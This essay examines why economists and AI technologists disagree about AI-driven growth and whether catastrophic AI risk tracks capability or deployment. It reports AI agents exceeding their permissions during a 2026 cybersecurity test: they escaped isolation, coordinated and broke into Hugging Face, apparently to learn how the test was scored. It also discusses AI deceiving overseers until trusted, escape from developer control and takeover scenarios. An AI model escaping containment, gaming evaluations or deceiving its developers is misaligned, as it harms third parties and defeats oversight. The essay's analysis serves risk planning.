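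Under the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.3 per cent for 2025 to 2029. But that scenario only has to come true by the end of 2030, so the forecast period could end before such AI exists. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what the AI would do once firms had it. The 2050 forecasts are a better test because they leave at least 14 years for adoption.

In the rapid scenario, economists forecast that people will use generative AI in 62 per cent of working hours in 2050, and AI experts forecast 60 per cent. But economists forecast growth of 3.5 per cent and AI experts forecast 5.3 per cent, so slow adoption probably explains little of the difference. However, the measure of use is crude, because it counts an hour in the same way whether AI corrects one email or does nearly everything, and it misses work that AI does without a person.

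### Do economists disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues also examined why economists' forecasts of growth by 2030 vary. They split the variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
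| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about how much economic growth the same AI would produce is about 50 times larger than disagreement about the AI itself. Karger and colleagues contrast this with Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

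Their result doesn't refute Cunningham, because he compared economists with AI insiders and this calculation compares economists with one another. The last share also had to be tiny, because the median economist thinks rapid progress would raise growth by less than a percentage point by 2030. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 per cent, a difference that therefore changes their overall growth forecasts by about 0.1 points. If they thought rapid progress would add ten points, the same difference would change the forecasts by 1.3 points.

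The scenarios may also hide some disagreement about capability. "Rapid" includes both AI that is slightly better than most workers and AI that is far better than anyone, so two people could use the label for different levels of capability. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was limited, because respondents' written explanations described fairly similar AI.

The strongest evidence for their view may come from a shorter version of the survey, which the LEAP panel answered in February 2026. The panel's median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20 per cent, twice the figure in the main study, yet the growth forecasts were almost the same. Different people answered the two surveys, but the results suggest that many economists could become much more optimistic about AI without expecting much more growth.

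### Why growth can stay modest after everyone uses AI

Suppose AI does half of all work at no cost, and every product needs both halves in fixed proportion, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. The people who used to do AI's half move to the other half, which doubles the number of people doing that work, so output doubles. Output then can't rise further until more of the other half is done, however good AI becomes at its half. A doubling over 15 years is growth of 4.7 per cent a year, within Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 per cent.

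In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work for free, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of work AI does | Output multiplied by | Annual growth over 15 years | Annual growth over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.7% | 15% |
| 75% | 4 | 9.7% | 32% |
| 90% | 10 | 17% | 58% |
| 99% | 100 | 36% | 151% |

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that even with strict bottlenecks, partial automation could raise economic growth to double digits for a while if it happened in less than ten years. But if AI automated half of all work in five years, the displaced workers would have to find jobs in the other half, and it would be hard to turn half the workforce into nurses and electricians that quickly.

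The bottleneck also slows growth gradually, as prices change. Suppose consumers spend half their money on things AI makes, where productivity rises by 20 per cent a year, and half on things people make, where it rises by 1 per cent. Overall productivity at first grows by 10.5 per cent a year. If consumers buy quantities of the two in fixed proportion, AI's products become so cheap that after ten years they account for only 15 per cent of spending. Overall growth is then just under 4 per cent a year, even though AI is improving as fast as before.

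Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) showed that the effect can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything. Coordination between AI agents, which Imas and colleagues consider the missing capability, could be another such bottleneck.

GDP also grows more slowly if people stop working. In the rapid scenario, economists expect output per hour to grow by 4 per cent a year by 2050 but GDP by only 3.5 per cent. They expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62 per cent to 55 per cent. Spread over 25 years, that fall would take about half a percentage point off annual growth, which matches the gap between the two growth rates.

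### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas disagree with the insiders, but not about capabilities. They say that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth only if five assumptions all hold.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | Firms adopt slowly, or the law reserves work for people |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Spending moves to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or services people want from a human |
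| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Workers lose income, or firms expect too few customers |
| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | Attacks damage businesses or infrastructure |
| AI automates research, so technology advances explosively | Experiments or computing power limit progress |

Only the first assumption is about the adoption lag. The second is about the bottleneck in the bicycle example, and that assumption could be false even if every firm used AI.

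On the third, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) adds that most economic studies of AI examine how much more it could produce, and few consider what people would want the extra output for. If AI made wills free, for example, hardly anyone would want a hundred. Demand would limit growth less if AI could also invent things people don't yet know they want, such as a cure for a disease.

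Moll and Imas are probably too strict in requiring all five conditions. Growth could briefly reach 15 per cent without faster research if AI came to do half of all work within five years, as in the table above. Faster research matters more for keeping growth high after that.

They have bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15 per cent or more in any year through 2033. The bet is a weak test of their forecast, because they would win even if growth reached 12 per cent, which they consider extremely unlikely.

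Moll and Imas also suggest starting with the size of the economy rather than its growth rate. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make Americans ten times as rich in 15 years, which few people would predict, and 100 times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas think insiders may be extrapolating from their immediate surroundings, where AI has changed almost everything, to the whole economy, most of which is unlike a software company.

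### The technologists' reply

If AI can do all work, including physical work, no human tasks remain to limit output. In the table, output rises without limit as AI's share approaches 100 per cent, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. Going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output by ten, as much as the first 90 per cent did.

Real output would still depend on machines, energy and materials. But the economy could build more machines much faster than it can raise more workers. In the standard model of growth, which Robert Solow developed, each additional machine adds less than the one before because the number of workers stays the same. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears:

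growth = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each year a dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output, people reinvest 30 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of the machinery wears out. The economy would grow by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10 per cent a year, without any new inventions. Growth would be lower if the machines were more expensive.

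Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that more AI workers would produce more ideas as well as more goods, so doubling the economy's inputs would more than double its output. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth ten times as fast as today's. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu gave such growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. That is a much weaker claim than 30 per cent growth by 2035.

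In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu also argues from history. Growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones. Their growth shows that a modern economy can physically expand that fast, but they could copy existing machines and methods, which the richest country can't do.

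Technologists also doubt that bottlenecks are as strict as the bicycle example implies. In GATE, people can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. A parameter, ρ, sets how easily they can do this, and fixed proportions correspond to an infinitely negative ρ. When AI does a share *s* of the work for free, effective labour rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(1 + 1/|ρ|)

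Potlogea and Ho give GATE's default value as −0.65. With that value, automating half of all work multiplies effective labour by 5.8 instead of 2. If capital kept pace, growth over 15 years would be 12.4 per cent a year instead of 4.7 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on what AI can do and how widely people use it, yet one could forecast single-digit growth and the other double-digit growth. Potlogea and Ho report that making the bottlenecks in GATE much stricter usually still leaves a large acceleration in growth, but GATE also assumes that people use AI for a task as soon as it can do it.

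The other part of the reply is that automated research compounds. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises a model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Its equation for new ideas is:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Q is the existing stock of ideas, R is research effort and q is a constant. λ measures how much additional research helps, and φ measures how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones.

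Suppose better technology pays for more AI researchers, so that R grows in step with Q. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to Q^(λ+φ−1), which rises over time if λ and φ add up to more than 1. Each doubling of the stock of ideas makes growth 19 per cent faster if they add up to 1.25, and 16 per cent slower if they add up to 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti based their numbers on more than 40 years of data. Coey thinks AI could raise both λ and φ by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Companies would also have strong reasons to direct research at whatever was limiting output, whereas the model spreads new ideas across all tasks. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

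Computing power could limit this loop. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI researchers run on the same scarce chips as their experiments. If their ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, a company should use all its chips for experiments and run no AI researchers. AI researchers become worth running only when they have better research intuition than anyone on the staff, which, according to the article, could happen soon. Aghion, Jones and Jones likewise found that bottlenecks within research could prevent explosive growth even after AI had automated much of it.

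### How much of the gap is a difference of stage

Figures from AI company insiders, such as Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent, are forecasts of economic growth, as economists' are, so very little of the gap comes from one group forecasting capability and the other growth. The distinction between capability, deployment and economic impact matters mainly because people expect different lags between these stages.

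To estimate roughly how much the lag could matter, suppose AI's effect on output follows the logistic curve for adoption. Extra growth then peaks at the midpoint, at about ln(*M*) × κ/4 a year, where *M* is how many times larger AI eventually makes the economy and κ is the speed of adoption.

| AI's eventual effect on output | Adoption as fast as among British firms (κ = 0.5) | Adoption as slow as for electric motors (κ = 0.118) |
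|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 33% | 7% |
| Twofold | 9% | 2% |

Slower adoption alone reduces the peak from 33 to 7 per cent, and a smaller effect alone reduces it to 9 per cent. These values are illustrative, but they cover most of the range in Cunningham's collection. On these numbers, the adoption lag could account for about half the gap in forecasts for the next decade.

The disagreement persists in longer-term forecasts, even though slow adoption should matter much less there because even a slow technology eventually spreads. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 per cent among superforecasters and 25 per cent among AI experts. After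 the two groups read each other's arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent and the AI experts' stayed at 25 per cent.

In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case, and their forecasts didn't converge either. The article's author, a sceptic about explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to overcome people's existing beliefs about how the world changes.

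Superforecasters are not economists, and some may have doubted that the necessary AI would exist by 2100. But an adoption lag of 20 or even 40 years could hardly produce a tenfold disagreement about the rest of the century. This and the similar forecasts of AI use in 2050 suggest that the lag explains perhaps half of the gap for 2035 and little of it for 2050 or later. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether the work AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy, and how long such work will exist.

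## Whether catastrophic risk follows capability or deployment

AI can't raise a country's output much until many people use it, but a single system, or a few people with access to one, might be enough to cause a disaster. If so, the slow spread of AI through the economy offers little protection, and anyone who waits for fast economic growth as a sign of danger could notice the danger too late.

The danger could also begin inside an AI company, because developers use and test their systems before releasing them. If AI took over AI research at one company, that company could build several generations of stronger systems while everyone else was still adopting the first.

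### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo (2020) was the first to make this argument in full, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, more than four years before *AI 2027*. He wanted forecasters to predict when the "point of no return" would come, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen well before any visible catastrophe, perhaps on the day a company finishes training a system that nobody later manages to stop.

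Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, but they may need different capabilities and take different lengths of time:

growth date = date of economically useful AI + time for it to spread

point of no return = date of dangerous AI + time for it to do irreversible damage

Suppose AI that can do most office and factory work arrives in 2029 and takes eight years to raise growth noticeably, while AI that can seize political power arrives in 2032 and takes one year to do so. The point of no return would come in 2033, four years before the growth starts in 2037, even though the useful AI arrived first. Kokotajlo argued that the two dates would match only if both the capabilities and the delays were similar, and he saw no reason to expect that.

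He gave several reasons why the second delay might be shorter, including price. AI has to cost less than workers to replace them, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for one brilliant strategist. In one of his scenarios, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 an hour, or about $88 million to run all year. A government could afford that, but it would be far too much to pay for an accountant's work.

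Politics and war can also move faster than industry, which has to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system might only have to persuade officials to keep ignoring the people who were warning about it, which is much easier than speeding up the world economy. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI for themselves rather than let it reach the market.

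Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. This shows that technology can shift power long before it raises growth. It is weaker evidence that a capability is dangerous as soon as it exists, because the Europeans had to deploy many ships and weapons.

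Kokotajlo called his view a strong opinion, lightly held. He accepted that growth might speed up at the same time as the point of no return, or years before it.

### Christiano's doubling times

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining the speed of AI takeoff by economic growth. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so a slow takeoff would include several years of extraordinary growth before output first doubled in a single year.

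Christiano thought AI would probably change the world before the most dangerous systems existed, because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and still useful. He expected somebody to build very powerful AI, and people to make a lot of money from it, before anyone built incredibly powerful AI. Governments would then face the most dangerous systems in an already changed world, although they might have only a few years to respond.

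How much warning they would get depends on how quickly AI's output grows. A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, uses a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table shows the growth of total output in each of the four years before it first doubles in one year, with the added assumption that human output grows by 3 per cent a year.

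| AI's output each year | Four years before | Three years before | Two years before | Last year before | Type of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | Slow |
| Grows fivefold | 3% | 4% | 8% | 28% | Fast |
| Grows tenfold | 3% | 3% | 4% | 14% | Fast |

If AI's output grows tenfold a year, economic growth looks normal until about a year before it becomes explosive. Official figures come out months late, so governments would have less than a year's notice.

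The reply raised the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to 40–50 per cent, though most of the increase came from cases close to the boundary. It also gave reasons to expect more warning than the model implies. People and AI will probably complement each other to some extent, as in the argument about bottlenecks, and computers and laboratories take time to build. On the other hand, companies might put most of their AI to work on AI research, where it could speed up progress long before it produced much for anyone else.

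The reply suggested using revenue to judge whether takeoff would be slow. If general-purpose AI earned tens of trillions of dollars before it became transformative, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would be much less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is $100 billion a year, which does not yet settle the question.

Regulation creates a different problem for Christiano's definition. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* points out that governments might keep even very strong AI out of industries such as housing and medicine. AI could then improve gradually for years, which most people would call slow, without producing the growth the definition requires.

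Kokotajlo preferred to define a slow takeoff by the conditions that would help people respond to the danger. These include smaller failures to learn from, widespread concern about AI, several competing projects, systems that differ from each other, and a world that has already become strange. Events in 2026 fit this definition better than Christiano's. There have been smaller failures, and AI companies' own staff are alarmed. But the journalist Derek Thompson found that GDP growth was still average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent, in an essay that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

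This shows that AI can become capable enough to solve famous mathematical problems, and to worry its own developers, without a noticeable change in GDP, though it doesn't show that the point of no return is close.

### Strong AI that outsiders can't see

Davidson, who modelled takeoff speeds, expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy (*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*). His longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes takeoff in capabilities from takeoff in economic impact. In the most extreme case it describes, AI has almost no economic impact until it takes over.

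Automating one company's research would hardly show up in GDP. If a company had 5,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and AI did ten times as much research as all of them combined, that work would be worth $50 billion at the researchers' old rates. This is less than 0.2 per cent of American output. Statisticians would record even less, because they generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs.

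Public releases are also becoming a worse guide to the models companies have internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees doubted these models could ever be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

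Mills's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check how large the gap is, but the companies have confirmed part of the story. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an August risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, data generation and work by AI agents. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than its Mythos model had brought earlier in the year. It was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

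Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would make it harder for criminals to get hold of the models, but it would do nothing to prevent accidents inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case of harm from internal use happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

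METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

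The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) says its agents also used accounts on four other services.

The models involved in the break-in included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so not all of them were secret. But no customer had asked for this work, and OpenAI had turned off its public safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A rule that applied only to released products would not have covered the break-in.

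Other incidents suggest that this was not an isolated event. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. None was a catastrophe, so they are evidence about where harm can begin but not about its possible scale.

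### Does danger depend on the power people hand over?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe the fear that more capability will give AI systems more power, which will then lead to a loss of control. They think people can limit how much power AI systems have even as the systems become more capable. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt this, so they try to make sure that a very powerful AI would not want to cause harm.

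Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must do well at less important decisions before it is given access to important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports the view that catastrophic risk depends on deployment. OpenAI decided how many agents to run, how long to run them, what they could connect to and which safeguards to turn off. Stricter choices would probably have prevented the attack. Afterwards OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, much as the robot's owner would have done.

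But nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face. They started with a few permissions and used their skills to get more. A weaker model with the same permissions would have been harmless, so a company can't decide how much power to give a system without knowing how capable it is. Anthropic's admission about its tests suggests that judging capability is getting harder.

The agents were also still being tested, the stage at which mistakes in the robot example are supposed to do little harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

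A good record in minor work would also mean little if a system could behave well until people trusted it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI to look for deception, and strengthen the outside systems that a dangerous AI would have to attack. One researcher who spoke to Mills expected that models smarter than people would succeed in deceiving them. The incidents of 2026 can't settle this, because investigators know only about the behaviour that somebody detected.

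The two sides disagree less about criminals and terrorists. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They base their forecast for jobs on slow diffusion, but they base their view of misuse on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Their work therefore doesn't support the claim that cyberattacks must also be decades away.

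Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders. Automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years, and defenders have made good use of them because they know their own systems best. But Kapoor and Narayanan also expect real danger for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have weak defences.

### The adaptation buffer

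In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also urged governments to pay more attention to adaptation alongside attempts to limit what AI can do.

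Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by controlling chips, protecting models from theft and building in safeguards. She thinks this would fail because a terrorist needs only AI that is good enough for a particular attack, and the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps falling, even as the best models get more expensive. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

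The length of the buffer depends on how fast training costs fall. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train at first. Attackers who can spend $1 million would have to wait for a thousandfold fall in cost to train their own, the same ratio as Newman's fall from $1,000 an hour to $1. But after only a tenfold fall, another developer with $100 million might train an equally capable model and publish it for anyone to download.

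| Fall in training cost per year | Time until the other developer can publish one | Time until attackers can train their own |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 30-fold | 8 months | 2 years |

The buffer ends as soon as attackers can get the capability by any means, so the middle column matters more. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at no more than a few months, which leaves little time to replace a hospital's old computers. Epoch's 13-fold annual fall is in the price of using AI to reach a given score, so it doesn't belong directly in this table.

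To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers modestly delay open releases of the most dangerous capabilities and that researchers forecast those capabilities earlier. In April 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. She sketched some preparations for biological attacks and cyberattacks, but warned that she is not an expert in either field. For biological attacks, they included screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner. For cyberattacks, they included helping infrastructure companies rework their security and building defensive tools with the best available models.

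In 2026 AI companies themselves began to create short buffers between capability and deployment. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April because it could help hackers, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

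Holding a model back helps only if defenders can use the time. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run itself. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, but access would have been more useful before the attack.

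Secrecy also shortens the time outsiders have to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. If a company develops the capability in January but tells nobody until July, and a rival publishes an equivalent model in October, outsiders get three months to prepare instead of nine.

Toner does not apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control. A system that its developer can't control might do serious harm before anyone else has a copy, so there may be no buffer.

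### Six risks and their stages

The stages of AI development matter differently for each kind of catastrophe.

| Risk | Stage it depends on | Date a safety planner should use |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Release, or theft of an unreleased model | When a model that could help an attacker becomes available to one |
| Cyberattack | Internal deployment for accidents, and release or theft for criminals | The first internal test for the developer, and the end of the adaptation buffer for everyone else |
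| Loss of control | Internal deployment | Before the developer first runs the system with tools or other access |
| Concentration of power | Internal deployment or use by one government | When one organisation could gain a decisive lead |
| Mass unemployment | Diffusion | When employers hand over most of the work in large occupations |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Diffusion | While governments and companies still depend on people |

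One attacker with access to AI could be enough for biological misuse, whether or not anybody else uses it. But the attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Axios mentions that Stanford researchers have used AI to create a synthetic virus. That shows what experts with a laboratory can do, but planners need to know when someone much less skilled could do something similar. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to concentrate on the physical steps of an attack, because controls on materials work whether or not the attacker used AI.

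Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles and can start earlier. A developer has to be ready by its first internal test, as OpenAI found. Hospitals and power companies are more likely to face attackers who get an AI model after its release, so they should plan for the date the buffer ends.

Loss of control has the earliest date of the six. A system that writes code, runs experiments or helps train its successor already has some power over its developer's computers, so the developer needs safeguards in place before using the system, even for tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's view gives the same date, because the first test is when people first give the system any power.

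Concentration of power could also begin inside a single organisation. A company might use AI to pull far ahead of its rivals, or a government might use it for surveillance and war before sectors such as healthcare adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions on AI could concentrate control of it. Keeping the strongest models inside AI companies could therefore make misuse less likely but concentration of power more likely.

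Mass unemployment can't happen until employers use AI to replace a large number of people. An AI accountant that exists only in a laboratory puts nobody out of work. Employment figures and surveys of AI use are good warnings of this risk, and a planner can reasonably rely on forecasts of AI adoption.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over institutions that still run smoothly, without any AI system disobeying anyone. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need them as workers and customers, so both have a reason to take account of what people want. That reason would weaken if AI did more and more of what people do now.

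This risk depends on wide deployment, but planners shouldn't wait until deployment is complete to act. People have the most leverage while institutions still need them, so the point of no return could come well before AI does all the work. GDP would be a particularly poor warning sign, because it could rise throughout. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect serious harm from the gradual effects of AI, such as inequality and the erosion of democracy, although they doubt it would threaten humanity's existence.

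### Counting back from the danger

A planner also has to allow for how long the preparations take:

latest start = date of the danger − time needed to prepare

Suppose AI that could help criminals attack power grids arrives in 2029, the adaptation buffer lasts one year, and securing the grid takes three. The work has to start by 2027, two years before the capability exists. If the same model could also escape its developer's control, that risk would have no buffer, and three years of containment work would have to start by 2026. A new system of unemployment benefits that takes five years to set up could wait until 2032 if employers won't hand most of the work to AI until 2037.

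For a risk that could be irreversible, a date earlier than the median forecast is usually a better basis for planning, at least for preparations that are cheap or would be useful anyway, such as detecting disease outbreaks sooner. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Someone who prepared only for 2047 would be accepting a one-in-ten chance of being 20 years late.

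Any risk that begins inside a company is also harder for governments to address, because they may not know that the capability exists. They can't learn this from forecasts of GDP or adoption, and by late 2026 they could no longer learn it from the list of released models. They would need developers to report what their strongest internal systems can do and how they use them.
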